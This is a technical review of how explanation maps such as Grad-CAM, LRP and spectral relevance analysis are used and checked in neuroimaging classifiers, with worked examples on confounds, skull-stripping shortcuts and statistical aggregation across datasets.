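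Suppose the researchers compare only patients and controls who answered questions about the story equally well, and the difference in average response shrinks from 0.6 to 0.1. If the spread stays the same, the AUC falls to Φ(0.14), or about 0.56. Most of the model's success was therefore tied to task performance. The language response may still not be an off-target feature, because a disease that damages language would also make people worse at answering questions about a story. Matching on performance can therefore remove the disease signal along with the effects of tiredness.

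### Rival explanations and what they predict

At least six explanations fit a map that highlights the language network. Researchers can tell them apart by testing what each predicts about data other than the map.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is correct |
|---|---|
| The disease causes a language deficit | Patients still differ from controls when both do the task equally well, and perhaps also at rest. |
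| Patients put less effort into the task, or find it harder | The response varies with attention or accuracy within each group. The model labels distracted controls as patients. |
| The groups differ in age or education | The response varies with age or schooling among controls alone. Age and education predict the label without a scan. |
| The groups had different instructions or native languages | The difference disappears among native speakers who receive the same instructions. |
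| The model uses the language response to cancel noise elsewhere | The language response alone separates the groups no better than chance, but the model does worse without it. |
| The map is misleading | Changing the activity in the language network hardly changes the score. |

Several of these can be true at once. Older patients may find a task harder, for example, and also have a mild language deficit.

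The invented example rules out the last two. The language response alone gives an AUC of 0.80, so it does more than cancel noise, and the model has no other input for the map to miss. Neither is ruled out for a real model with thousands of voxels. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, conclude that explanation maps respond mainly to how much a feature stands out in the input, not to how informative it is about the label. Language areas that respond strongly to a story could therefore receive high values partly because their signal is strong.

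Effort is harder to separate from language than it appears in the table, because it can raise brain activity as well as lower it. *Cognitive control and its impact on recovery from aphasic stroke* (Brownsett, Warren and colleagues, 2013) compared 16 people with aphasia, a loss of language ability after brain damage, with healthy volunteers. Both groups listened to simple sentences and repeated them, but some of the volunteers' sentences were distorted enough to be hard to understand. The distorted speech increased the volunteers' activity in the midline frontal cortex, a region involved in attention and control. The patients showed activity in the same region while listening to ordinary speech.

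A classifier could therefore separate these patients from controls by increased activity in a healthy cognitive control system. Activity in that region also correlated with how well the patients described a picture, so a feature's correlation with severity is weak evidence that it comes from the language network itself.

The location of the activity may not show whether it reflects language, either. Brownsett and colleagues warn that researchers too readily attribute activity near Broca's area, the frontal part of the language network, to language. They cite an fMRI study in which some voxels inside Broca's area responded to language and neighbouring ones responded to many kinds of task. A coarse explanation map would merge the two kinds of voxel.

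Resting scans help separate differences in the language network from differences in task performance, because volunteers have no task to perform. *Resting-State and Task-Based Functional Brain Connectivity in Developmental Dyslexia* reports that dyslexic readers had weaker connectivity between the left posterior temporal areas and the left inferior frontal gyrus, which contains Broca's area. Almost all of these differences were present both at rest and during two reading tasks, so differences in performance during the scan cannot fully explain them. Resting scans can still be confounded, since patients may be sleepier than controls or move more.

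### Groups that differ in more than the diagnosis

In the study closest to the invented example, *Machine learning–XGBoost analysis of language networks to classify patients with epilepsy* (2017), Torlay, Perrone-Bertolotti and colleagues scanned 16 patients with epilepsy and 39 healthy controls during two language tasks. In one, participants read made-up words and looked for a given speech sound. In the other, they judged whether a word named something living. The researchers measured the response in five frontal and temporal regions on each side of the brain during each task, which gave 20 features in total.

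The researchers then tested 135 preset combinations of these features. The same combination performed best in all twelve repeats of the analysis. It covered the left middle temporal gyrus and part of the left inferior frontal gyrus during the judgements about word meaning. The average AUC was 0.91 on people the model had not been trained on. Torlay and colleagues interpret this as a reorganisation of language areas in the patients' left hemispheres, which is plausible because seizures that start in or near these areas can disrupt them.

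The classifier received only language regions, so it could not have relied on any others. The result shows that these regions carry information about the label, but not that they carry more than the rest of the brain. The groups also differed in age and handedness. Patients were 35.3 years old on average and controls were 26.5. If ages were roughly normally distributed in each group, age alone would give an AUC of about 0.77. Fifteen of the 39 controls were left-handed, compared with one of the 16 patients, and left-handed people more often process language on the right side of the brain or on both sides. The paper describes no adjustment for either difference.

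A study of dyslexia raises the same problem and also uses explanation maps. In *Visual Explanation for Identification of the Brain Bases for Developmental Dyslexia*, Tomaz Da Silva, Esper and colleagues (2021) scanned 16 dyslexic children and 16 typical readers in Brazil. The children saw 60 real and invented words, one at a time, and pressed a button to show whether each was real. The best network, designed by an automated search, classified the scans with 94.83% accuracy. A simpler network reached 85.71%, and a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, reached 70%.

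The typical readers averaged 8.44 years and the dyslexic readers 9.63, although the text describes the groups as matched for age. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. On the task in the scanner, the typical readers scored 54.68 and the dyslexic readers 35.06. These are probably numbers of correct answers out of 60, since 35% would be worse than guessing. Under the same assumption of normal distributions, age alone would give an AUC of about 0.88 and the task score about 0.90. The researchers adjusted for age in a separate comparison of brain activation, but they don't describe doing so for the network. The network could have used brain maturity, or whether children could do the task or were struggling with it.

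The Grad-CAM maps highlight the classic frontal language area for dyslexic readers, the reverse of the invented example, and do not show typical readers standing out by their language network. For dyslexic readers, the main regions were the inferior frontal gyrus on both sides, the left superior frontal gyrus, the right middle temporal gyrus and the right angular gyrus. For typical readers, they were the right postcentral gyrus, left precuneus, left superior occipital gyrus and right insula.

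Comparing the maps with existing knowledge of dyslexia is a weak test of the model, though Tomaz Da Silva and colleagues take the match as support for it. *The Functional Neuroanatomy of Reading Intervention* describes reduced activity in the left hemisphere's reading network, including the left inferior frontal gyrus, as the most consistent finding in reading disability. The dyslexia paper also cites increased activity in right frontal regions as possible compensation. Grad-CAM does not show whether activity in a region was high or low, so a frontal region on either side could count as a match. The region labels are also imprecise. Of the 64 voxels in the cluster labelled "right insula", only two lay in the insula and 32 lay in white matter, the brain's wiring, where fMRI signals are weak.

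The accuracy of 94.83% is hard to interpret. The researchers used 80% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. Ten per cent of 32 children is about three, and a test on three children can only give 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. If 94.83% is a simple proportion, the smallest test that could produce it has 58 items, with 55 classified correctly. The test set may have contained several images of each child, or the figure may be an average over repeated runs.

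The researchers also enlarged the data set with altered copies of the scans, adding noise or shifting the contrast. If copies of one child's scan ended up in both the training and the test data, the network could have succeeded by recognising the child. The paper does not state that the split kept each child's images together. An earlier version, *Visual Explanation for Identification of the Brain Bases for Dyslexia* (Tomaz Da Silva, Esper and colleagues, 2020), gives the same proportions for the split and does not state this either. The maps may therefore explain a model that cannot diagnose dyslexia in a new child.

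### The same network for different conditions

Migraine is a less obvious candidate for a language difference. In *Functional connectivity of the language area in migraine*, Gou, Yang and colleagues (2023) scanned 31 patients and 17 controls at rest. They divided each brain into 379 regions, computed the connectivity between every pair, and trained a classifier on the results. They then used Shapley values to divide the classifier's score among the connections. When they combined these shares by network, the language network contributed the most.

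The design rules out several rival explanations. Participants did no task, so differences in performance can't explain the result. The two groups had the same median age, everyone was right-handed, and nobody was taking medication. But 84% of the patients were women, compared with 47% of the controls. Knowing only a person's sex would give an AUC of 0.68, the same as the classifier achieved before tuning. This may be a coincidence, and the researchers did include sex as a covariate. After they tuned the model's settings, the AUC rose to 0.86. They used five-fold cross-validation but describe no separate test group, so some of that gain may come from fitting the settings to these 48 people.

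The label "language network" also covers more than language. The most influential single feature was the connection between area 45, a part of Broca's area, and a region of the cingulate cortex that the software assigns to a different network. Gou and colleagues note that area 45 also takes part in sensorimotor learning, and that none of the regions involved is solely a language area. They assigned regions to networks based on earlier literature and did not use a language task to locate the language network in each person. A change in pain processing or attention could therefore be labelled as a change in the language network.

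The same analysis software produced a similar result for a different condition. *Use of machine learning to identify functional connectivity changes* (Shen, Lu and colleagues, 2022) compared 36 healthy controls with 35 people who reported memory decline and 19 who had mild cognitive impairment, a measurable decline that often precedes dementia. The AUCs ranged from 0.73 to 0.84, and language networks again had the strongest association with the classification. The link to language may be real, since the people with mild cognitive impairment did worse than controls at naming pictures. But if language connectivity distinguishes controls both from people with migraine and from people at risk of dementia, it may reflect something many illnesses share, such as poor sleep or worry. The software or its division of the brain into networks could also favour these regions.

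A dispute over another brain-mapping method, lesion network mapping, shows how a procedure might repeatedly produce the same network. Researchers use it to look for the network behind a disorder by combining the locations of brain injuries with data on how healthy brains are connected. According to The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*, a team led by the neuroscientist van den Heuvel found that the maps increasingly resemble the typical pattern of connections as researchers add more patients, and that injuries in random locations produced essentially the same map.

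Researchers who use lesion network mapping object that they do test whether a map is specific to a disorder. The Transmitter's *Overdue debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* also quotes František Váša of King's College London, who thinks the truth lies between the two positions. The method involves no classifier, but a similar check would suit the migraine and dementia-risk models. Researchers could divide people into two groups at random, run the same software, and see whether the language network still ranks first.

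### A map for controls that marks the cerebellum

In a model of dementia, the map for the control class marked an unexpected region. *Quantifying brain metabolism from FDG‐PET images into a probability of Alzheimer's dementia* (Yee, Popuri and Beg, 2019) used positron emission tomography (PET) with a radioactive form of sugar to measure how much sugar each part of the brain takes up. The study trained a network on 752 scans from 359 healthy people and 459 scans from 237 people with dementia. Unlike the dyslexia papers, this one states that all of each person's scans stayed on the same side of the split. The AUC was 0.976.

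The average Grad-CAM map for "dementia" highlighted the posterior cingulate cortex, where Alzheimer's disease typically reduces sugar uptake. The average map for "control" highlighted the cerebellum, at the back of the brain below the cortex, a result Yee and colleagues call surprising. A second map, based on gradients, seemed to show the opposite relationship, with a higher signal in the cerebellum raising the probability of dementia.

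The two maps are compatible if controls typically have a relatively low cerebellar signal, since Grad-CAM does not show whether the signal in a region was high or low. The scaling of the scans could explain the low signal. The scans came with an average intensity of one, and the researchers then rescaled the values to run from 0 to 1, so the value in one region depends on the rest of the brain. Suppose the brightest region of a healthy brain has an uptake of 1.25 and the cerebellum 1.0. On a scale where the brightest value is 1, the cerebellum is at 0.80. If disease lowers the brightest value to 1.10, the cerebellum rises to 0.91, although its uptake has not changed.

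In that case the model would be using a real effect of the disease, but the map would place it in the wrong part of the brain. This would not be a shortcut in the same sense as a scanner trace, though the model might fail on scans that another hospital had scaled differently. Alternatively, Yee and colleagues suggest that some regions may work harder to compensate for damaged ones. They cite one study that found reduced cerebellar metabolism in dementia and a later one that found an increase. They also warn that the gradient map may contain artefacts. Retraining the network on scans scaled to a different reference region would help to decide between these explanations, because an effect of scaling should then shrink or move.

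### When the language network could be the right answer

For schizophrenia, a map that marks the language network could be correct. Bleich-Cohen, Poyurovsky and colleagues (2014), in *Does Co-Morbid Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder Modify the Abnormal Language Processing in Schizophrenia Patients?*, measured how far language activity in the inferior frontal gyrus favours the usual left side. Volunteers heard the name of an object, such as a cup, and silently thought of a verb that went with it. The researchers counted the active voxels on the left (L) and right (R) and computed a lateralisation index:

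LI = (L − R) / (L + R)

Healthy controls had an average index of 0.3, which corresponds to 65 active voxels on the left for every 35 on the right. The average was −0.07 in patients with schizophrenia and −0.02 in patients with both schizophrenia and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), so neither group favoured the left side. Patients with OCD alone averaged 0.24, close to the controls.

Poor performance does not easily explain the result. Outside the scanner, everyone did the task aloud without errors, and reaction times did not differ reliably between the groups. A simple lack of effort also fits poorly, because it should weaken the response on both sides. The patients with schizophrenia had fewer active voxels than controls on the left but more on the right. A classifier could use that increase on the right as evidence of schizophrenia, rather than the absence of a normal response on the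 left.

The OCD group provides a check that a two-group study lacks. A detector of schizophrenia should label people with OCD as controls, while a model that merely recognised healthy volunteers would be more likely to label them as having schizophrenia. A model that labelled people by their lateralisation, with a threshold halfway between the averages for controls and people with schizophrenia, would place the average patient with OCD among the controls.

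The evidence is limited because each group had fewer than 20 people after exclusions, and the task was silent, so the researchers had no direct record of what volunteers did in the scanner. All the patients with schizophrenia took antipsychotic drugs, compared with three of the 15 patients with OCD alone, so medication could have caused the difference in this sample. In response, Bleich-Cohen and colleagues cite earlier studies that found reduced lateralisation in unmedicated patients and at the onset of schizophrenia, before treatment began. Those studies make a real language difference the more likely explanation in schizophrenia, but a classifier trained on medicated patients could still rely on the drugs' effects.

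## What have explanation maps revealed in structural brain scans?

Structural scans involve no task, so they avoid a problem in the language studies, where patients could perform worse than controls. A classifier can still pick up traces left by the scanner or the software. In several studies, the explanation maps highlight the outer edge of the brain, or the empty space around it, rather than the regions where the disease does the most damage.

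### Eight versions of the same scans

In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) tested whether skull-stripping gives networks a shortcut. They used 990 scans of 159 patients and 990 scans of 201 healthy controls from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI). They matched the groups for age and sex, and never put one person's scans in both the training and the test data.

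Software first warped each head to fit a standard template. The researchers then prepared eight versions of every scan, four showing the whole head and four showing only the brain. In each set, one version kept its shades of grey. The other three were black and white, with voxels brighter than a threshold shown in white and the rest in black. The thresholds were 13.75%, 27.5% and 41.25% of the typical brightness of white matter. The black-and-white versions lose the contrast between grey and white matter but keep the shapes. At the lowest threshold, the brain-only version is close to a silhouette.

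For each version, the researchers trained the same small network 30 times, using ten random divisions of the data and three sets of starting weights. They left out runs in which training failed to converge. The average accuracies were:

| Version of the scan | Whole head | Skull-stripped |
|---|---|---|
| Shades of grey | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, threshold 13.75% | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Black and white, threshold 27.5% | 72.7% | 79.6% |
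| Black and white, threshold 41.25% | 78.0% | 81.6% |

Skull-stripping raised accuracy on grey scans by more than ten percentage points. After skull-stripping, converting the brain to black and white lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 points, and by almost nothing at the highest threshold. Evidently the network can classify scans without the contrast between grey and white matter. The study's significance tests found few differences between the skull-stripped versions, but they add little information beyond these averages, because each test set contained only about 54 people and a test could easily miss a difference of a few points.

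The researchers made LRP maps with α = 1 and β = 0. For the network trained on grey, skull-stripped scans, most of the relevance lies along the boundary of the brain tissue. Among the other seven versions, the near-silhouettes have the map most similar to this network's, with a correlation of 0.58. The whole-head maps correlate with it at only 0.08 to 0.23.

Part of that gap comes from the method. Skull-stripping sets the background to zero, and this LRP rule gives no relevance to zero-valued voxels, so all the skull-stripped maps are blank in the same places. Comparing only the strongest voxels is a stricter test. Among the voxels that carry the top 10% of relevance in either map, the grey and near-silhouette versions share 15%, while the whole-head versions share 1% or less with the same grey, skull-stripped version. At the middle threshold, the maps begin to include the ventricles, the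 fluid-filled spaces inside the brain, and at the highest threshold they also include the hippocampus.

### The brain's outline as artefact or atrophy

In an unprocessed scan, the brain borders on fluid, membranes and bone. Skull-stripping software replaces these with zeros, which creates a sharp edge whose position depends on the software. If the software tends to cut too deep or too shallow in shrunken brains, a network could recognise patients by those errors.

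An earlier paper by the same group, *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning* (Tinauer, Heber and colleagues, 2022), shows how much preprocessing can change where the relevance falls. It used scans of 128 patients and 290 controls from a single scanner. When the network received whole-head scans, the highest relevance was in the scalp and skull. After skull-stripping, it was at the edge of the brain. The patients and controls were the same both times, so the preprocessing must have caused the change.

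The brain's outline can also be informative for reasons unrelated to illness. Wargnier Dauchelle, Grenier and Sdika (2024), in *An unexpected confounder*, found that networks classifying scans from different databases used brain shape even where it had no clinical relevance. Warping the scans to match their brain contours removed the effect. The ADNI study had also warped its scans, so large differences in brain shape are unlikely to explain its results, but small mismatches at the edge could remain.

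The outline may instead show real atrophy, the loss of brain tissue. Alzheimer's disease thins the cortex and widens the gap between brain and skull, and warping a brain to a template does not fully undo this. Tinauer and colleagues chose their thresholds so that the black-and-white scans would preserve patterns of atrophy.

One result in the table supports this reading. The network reached 78.0% accuracy on whole-head scans converted to black and white at the highest threshold, nearly seven points more than on whole-head scans in grey. The threshold probably turned the dark fluid around and inside the brain black, which would make the natural edges of the tissue as sharp as a skull-stripped outline. The network could then have measured shrinkage without skull-stripping.

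The 2022 study by Tinauer and colleagues adds a second piece of evidence from a simple statistical model that used three volumes from each scan, those of the whole brain, the grey matter and the ventricles. Its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 82.0%, about the same as the 82.1% of their best network trained on skull-stripped scans. The procedure for measuring these volumes did not use the networks' brain masks, so errors in those masks cannot explain the result. Atrophy alone is enough to reach this accuracy, although this does not prove that the networks used it.

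Comparing the networks on scans from another hospital would only partly explain the advantage of skull-stripping. If the advantage disappeared, the likely cause would be something particular to the ADNI scans. If it persisted, the cause could be atrophy, or the same software making the same mistakes on the new scans.

Another possibility is that the skull only adds irrelevant information. In *A multi-modal graph-based framework for Alzheimer’s disease detection*, skull-stripping raised the accuracy of an MRI classifier from 78.2% to 82.0%, which the paper attributes to the removal of noise and irrelevant features. This may also partly explain the results of the ADNI study, but it does not explain how a network could reach 78% on near-silhouettes, which show little more than the outline.

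The outline could therefore reflect atrophy, a trace of the processing, or both. Tinauer and colleagues call their finding shortcut learning, but their eight versions only separate shape from texture and can't distinguish atrophy from mask error. Using the same mask on every aligned scan would come closer to doing that. Even if the network does rely on atrophy, atrophy is a rather crude sign of Alzheimer's disease, because brains also shrink in healthy ageing and in other dementias.

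A network can perform well without relying on the outline. In the 2022 study, Tinauer and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewarded relevance inside the brain. On whole-head scans with a simple linear alignment, balanced accuracy rose from 74.3% to 86.2%, and the relevance moved to tissue beside the ventricles. These maps are not an independent check on the model, because the training shaped them directly. The study also had no separate test set, so all of its accuracies are probably somewhat inflated.

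### A rim around the brain in autism

A similar pattern has appeared in autism, which does not involve Alzheimer's-type atrophy. *Identifying Autism-Related Neurobiomarkers Using Hybrid Deep Learning Models* (Chen, 2025) used structural scans of 1,112 people, 539 of them autistic, from 17 research sites. A network learned features from the skull-stripped scans, and a support vector machine classified people from those features. Accuracy was 76% and the AUC was 0.80 on sites not used to train either model.

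Chen averaged the Grad-CAM maps for each group and subtracted the controls' average from the autistic group's. The highest values form a rim along the outer boundary of the brain in all three viewing directions. Lower values, which favour "control", lie nearer the centre. Chen warns that skull-stripping, alignment or resampling may have produced part of the rim, and treats the rim as information about the model rather than about autism. Chen did the project independently as a high-school student and leaves checks on the maps to future work.

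Testing on unseen sites makes a scanner shortcut less likely but offers little protection against a preprocessing shortcut, because the same program stripped the skulls at every site. If that program leaves a slightly different edge in autistic participants' scans, perhaps because they moved more, the edge would also help the model at a new site. Tinauer and colleagues also mention patients' involuntary movements as a possible source of misleading features in skull-stripped scans.

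Autism may involve real differences in the cortex, which lies just inside the highlighted rim, and Grad-CAM is too coarse to separate the cortex from the edge that skull-stripping creates. The maps also explain a temporary output layer that Chen used to train the network and then discarded, not the support vector machine that made the final classifications. The highlighting at the rim is a good reason to rerun the model with different skull-stripping software, but it is weak evidence about which feature produced the AUC of 0.80.

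### Seven schizophrenia networks with similar accuracy

If several networks diagnose a disease equally well by detecting the same changes in the brain, their maps should roughly agree. Jelitzki, Reichenbach and Windberger (2026), in *Decision processes in 3D structural MRI schizophrenia classification evaluated with saliency maps*, tested this with scans of 101 patients and 91 controls. They trained two networks from scratch and adapted five that other teams had trained on data ranging from videos of human movement to brain scans. All seven had average accuracy above 70% and AUCs between 0.75 and 0.85, and their accuracy did not differ reliably.

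The Grad-CAM maps differed widely. The researchers took the best-performing run of each network and mapped the held-out scans it had classified correctly. They measured how much of the saliency lay inside the brain, plus a margin to allow for Grad-CAM's blur. A network failed if more than half of its saliency lay outside this area. Four of the seven networks failed: Sequence 1, OhNet, Med3D and RiekeNet.

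These scans were skull-stripped, so the networks had no scalp or bone to use. An empty background that is the same in everyone cannot separate patients from controls. Filters near the edge of the brain may have responded to its outline, and Grad-CAM may then have placed that response in grid cells over the background. Or the maps may be wrong about what the networks used.

Jelitzki and colleagues suspect that networks with implausible maps memorised the data set. Memorisation alone would not give an accuracy above 70% on people outside the training set, although the researchers also used these held-out scans to tune the networks, which could inflate the figure. A shortcut present in both the training and held-out scans would explain the accuracy better. The scans came from three sites, and the study did not test the networks on a site left out of training.

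Saliency outside the brain is therefore a useful warning, but its absence does not rule out a shortcut. Many shortcuts lie inside the brain, as *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025) found for sex and race in Alzheimer's classifiers. The 50% limit is also lenient, because a map that spreads its saliency evenly over the image will pass if the brain fills more than half of it.

The researchers judged the maps for controls less strictly. Because each network had only one output, they reasoned that it had to learn a single set of features. If those are the features of schizophrenia, a control is someone who lacks them, so the map for a control need not be well focused.

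A model with a single output can detect features of either group, though. The invented one-sided model of the language response has a single output but detects only the strong response typical of controls, and its maps for typical patients are blank. Under a lenient rule for controls, a model could therefore pass even if it recognises healthy volunteers by something irrelevant to the disease.

Three networks passed, but the researchers dropped one of them because its saliency had nearly the same centre in patients and controls. For each of the remaining two, BrainID and ResNet18, they compared the patients' and controls' maps at every voxel and found one large cluster where the groups differed.

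Some of this difference comes from the way the groups were compared. Because the networks have a single output, the patients' maps show what raised the score for schizophrenia, while the controls' maps show what lowered it. Grad-CAM would therefore tend to highlight different places for the two groups even if the anatomy there were similar. The researchers also chose these networks partly because the two groups' maps had different centres.

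Among the 1% of voxels with the largest group differences, BrainID and ResNet18 had none in common. Two random selections of 1% from the same area would share about 1% of their voxels, so the overlap was no better than chance at this level of detail. The results matched better for whole regions. Within the overlap of the two full clusters, the strongest voxels were again mostly frontal. The right superior frontal gyrus and a triangular section of the right inferior frontal gyrus, which mirrors part of Broca's area on the left, appeared in every analysis.

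Earlier studies also found frontal changes in schizophrenia, which is why Jelitzki and colleagues consider the result plausible. But those studies found temporal and subcortical changes as well, so a map highlighting most regions of the brain would have matched some earlier finding. The disagreement between the networks is more informative. Either they reached similar accuracy by using different features, or Grad-CAM misrepresented at least one of them. In both cases, a map from a single network would have been a poor guide to the biology of schizophrenia.

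### Dementia maps checked against known pathology

A match between an explanation map and known pathology is more informative when researchers also measure how well an irrelevant map matches. Leonardsen, Persson and colleagues (2024) did this in *Constructing personalized characterizations of structural brain aberrations in patients with dementia*, using networks trained on 854 people with dementia and 854 controls of similar age and the same sex, from the same sites. For ADNI, which has many scanners, they matched controls to patients on magnetic field strength instead of exact site. The AUC was 0.908.

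Leonardsen and colleagues made LRP maps and kept only the positive relevance, which counts as evidence for dementia. They averaged the maps of the 697 patients whom the networks classified correctly and compared the result with a reference map built from 394 published experiments on where brain tissue changes in dementia. The similarity between the two maps was 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match.

They then repeated the comparison with three kinds of map that should have little to do with dementia:

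| Source of the map | Similarity to the reference map |
|---|---|
| Network trained to detect dementia | 0.64 |
| Network trained to tell men from women | 0.41 |
| Network with random weights | 0.40 |
| Dementia network given random images | 0.12 |

Even an untrained network produces a map that somewhat resembles the reference, probably because brain anatomy shapes both. The evidence about dementia is therefore the gap between 0.64 and 0.41, and a similarity of 0.40 would not be evidence at all. Neither the autism study nor the schizophrenia study compared its maps with those of an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of their agreement with earlier research such a network would have matched.

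The regions with the most relevance were the nucleus accumbens, the amygdala and the parahippocampal gyrus, all of which dementia affects strongly. Surprisingly, the hippocampus was not among them. Leonardsen and colleagues think the networks work broadly as atrophy detectors, which have to rely on gaps around a structure rather than the structure itself, so LRP may place the relevance next to the hippocampus. The same reasoning applies to the Alzheimer's networks that used the outline. A network that measures shrinkage should produce relevance at edges, so relevance at an edge is not enough to show that preprocessing caused it.

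The researchers also tested whether the highlighted regions affected the network's predictions. They found the voxel with the highest relevance, replaced a cube of 15 × 15 × 15 voxels around it with random noise, and ran the scan through the network again. They did this 20 times per scan. When they used the dementia maps to choose the voxels, the predicted probability of dementia averaged 0.231 below its starting value over the course of the test. With the three other kinds of map, the average drop was 0.009 or less.

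This result shows that the dementia maps found regions the network uses, but not that the network is right to use them. A map that correctly located a scanner artefact would also pass the test, which Leonardsen and colleagues acknowledge is partly circular. The comparison with published pathology links the regions to the disease, but only on average. In individual cases, the maps of patients the networks had failed to identify looked just like those of healthy controls, so a map gave no sign that the diagnosis was wrong.

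Neither check could have revealed relevance outside the brain, because the researchers set it to zero there to remove edge effects. Before training, they had aligned the scans only by shifting and rotating them, so differences in brain size and shape remained. The networks may therefore have used the brain's outline as well as the regions in the reference map.

Tests on people outside the training data give stronger evidence that the networks detect disease. Leonardsen and colleagues applied the networks to 1,138 people who had mild cognitive impairment at their first scan. In those who later developed dementia, the average predicted probability before diagnosis was 0.65, compared with 0.33 in those whose condition stayed stable. Age and sex alone predicted who would have dementia five years later with an AUC of 0.515. Adding the network's output raised the AUC to 0.889, and adding a summary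 of the LRP maps raised it slightly further, to 0.903.

Differences in how a study recruits patients and healthy controls cannot easily explain this, because everyone in the group started with the same diagnosis. Skull-stripping errors that grow as the brain shrinks could still contribute, but they would then reflect disease progression rather than recruitment differences.

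## How can many maps be turned into evidence about a whole dataset?

A researcher who sees the hippocampus highlighted in a few explanation maps may feel reassured too soon. Hofmann, Goltermann and colleagues (2025), in *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis*, warn of confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what one already expects. Even neuroimaging experts have little intuition about what a map of a brain scan should look like, whereas most people can judge whether a map of a cat photograph should highlight the ears.

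A few maps can also miss a shortcut because not every image contains it, as Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. If the cue appears in a fifth of the scans, a researcher who inspects five random maps has a 33% chance of seeing no scan with the cue. With ten maps, the chance is still 11%.

Some cues are invisible to people, so looking at more maps would not help them recognise these cues. For example, networks can tell men's brain scans from women's, but according to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, clinicians generally cannot identify the features that would let them do so reliably.

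### From voxels to brain regions

Most analyses of whole datasets use an atlas, a standard division of the brain into named regions. A typical procedure has five steps:

1. Compute a map for each person in the test data.
2. Align each scan to a common template and apply the same transformation to its map.
3. Add up or average the map's values within each region.
4. Compare patients with controls in every region.
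5. Correct the results for the number of regions tested.

Alignment is never perfect. *Uncovering convolutional neural network decisions for diagnosing multiple sclerosis on conventional MRI* used only linear alignment and warns that relevance may fall slightly outside the region it belongs to. *Investigation of Deep-Learning-Driven Identification of Multiple Sclerosis Patients Based on Susceptibility-Weighted Images* smoothed the aligned maps before averaging them, which makes small misalignments matter less but blurs detail. Hofmann and colleagues avoided most of the problem by leaving the maps unaligned and using software to outline the regions in each person's brain.

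The choice between sums and averages also affects the result. The values in an LRP map add up to the model's output, so in a larger brain the same output is spread over more voxels and each voxel receives less. Hofmann and colleagues therefore compared people by the sum in each region. Averages are better for comparing regions within one brain, where a region can have a large sum just because it is large. With either measure, positive and negative values in the same region can cancel out.

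A permutation test shows whether a difference between groups is larger than chance would produce. The researcher calculates the difference in a region's average relevance between patients and controls, shuffles the diagnoses among the participants, and calculates it again. After *N* shuffles, of which *b* gave a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is:

p = (1 + b) / (1 + N)

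If 12 of 9,999 shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the real one, *p* is 0.0013. If a person has several scans, all of them must receive the same shuffled diagnosis. Some studies instead use rank-based tests, which do not assume a normal distribution. *An interpretable generative multimodal neuroimaging-genomics framework for decoding Alzheimer's disease* averaged its maps over 55 regions and compared four diagnostic groups with one such test, the Kruskal-Wallis test.

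Testing every region in a 68-region atlas means running 68 tests. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about three would be significant by chance, and if the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false result would be 97%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.0007. A less strict correction limits the expected share of false results among the significant ones. *Assortative mixing in micro-architecturally annotated brain connectomes* did this with the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which remains valid when the tests depend on each other, as tests of neighbouring brain regions do.

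Even a corrected result can be less informative than it looks. When a map's values add up to the model's score, a working model almost guarantees a difference between the groups, because patients have higher scores than controls on average and the extra score has to come from somewhere in the brain. A significant region shows where the evidence for the model's score came from, but that evidence could still be a shortcut.

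Comparing the maps with separate measurements of the brain gives more information. Hofmann and colleagues used networks that estimate a person's age from a scan, and correlated the relevance in each of 68 cortical regions with the thickness of the cortex there. Among 1,855 people, thinner cortex was associated with stronger evidence for an older age, as expected, in 42 regions after Bonferroni correction. The correlations ranged from −0.09 to −0.44. In a sample this large, even a correlation of −0.09 is statistically significant, although it accounts for less than 1% of the variation.

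In the same study, the researchers expected the networks to use perivascular spaces, small fluid-filled channels around blood vessels that become more common with age. But a planned test found that, in networks trained on standard anatomical scans, relevance in these spaces was no higher than the brain's average. Some of the spaces did overlap with high relevance in individual maps, so a few selected maps could have supported the opposite conclusion.

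### Spectral relevance analysis and the horse pictures

Averaging the maps across all patients can hide a shortcut that the model uses for only some patients. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups maps by similarity.

Their best-known example is a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of image model, trained on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright watermark in one corner, and the LRP maps highlighted the watermark more than the horse. Cutting out the watermark weakened the model's decision considerably, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classification from "car" to "horse". Removing the watermark had almost no effect on a deep network trained for the same task. Later researchers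 have challenged the watermark finding, as the next section explains.

The researchers had already noticed the watermark by looking at individual maps, so the horse pictures were a test of whether SpRAy could find a known shortcut. The preprint, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), describes the procedure in detail:

1. Compute a map for every picture in a class.
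2. Shrink each map to 20 × 20 cells by adding up the relevance in each cell.
3. Link each map to the *k* maps most similar to it, where *k* is the logarithm of the number of maps.
4. Calculate the eigenvalues of the resulting network of links.
5. Look for a sudden jump in the eigenvalues, which indicates the number of groups, and assign each map to a group.

The links form a matrix W, in which wᵢⱼ is 1 if either map is among the other's nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise. A second matrix, D, holds each map's number of links on its diagonal. The graph Laplacian is:

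L = D − W

An eigenvalue of L is a number λ for which some non-zero vector v satisfies Lv = λv. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. For example, if the first of four maps is linked to the second and the third to the fourth, each with weight 1, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. Adding a link of weight 0.1 between the second and third maps changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.095, 2 and about 2.1. Only one is now exactly zero, but the jump after the second value still indicates two groups. Real maps usually have weak links like this between groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of L to compare classes with different numbers of pictures.

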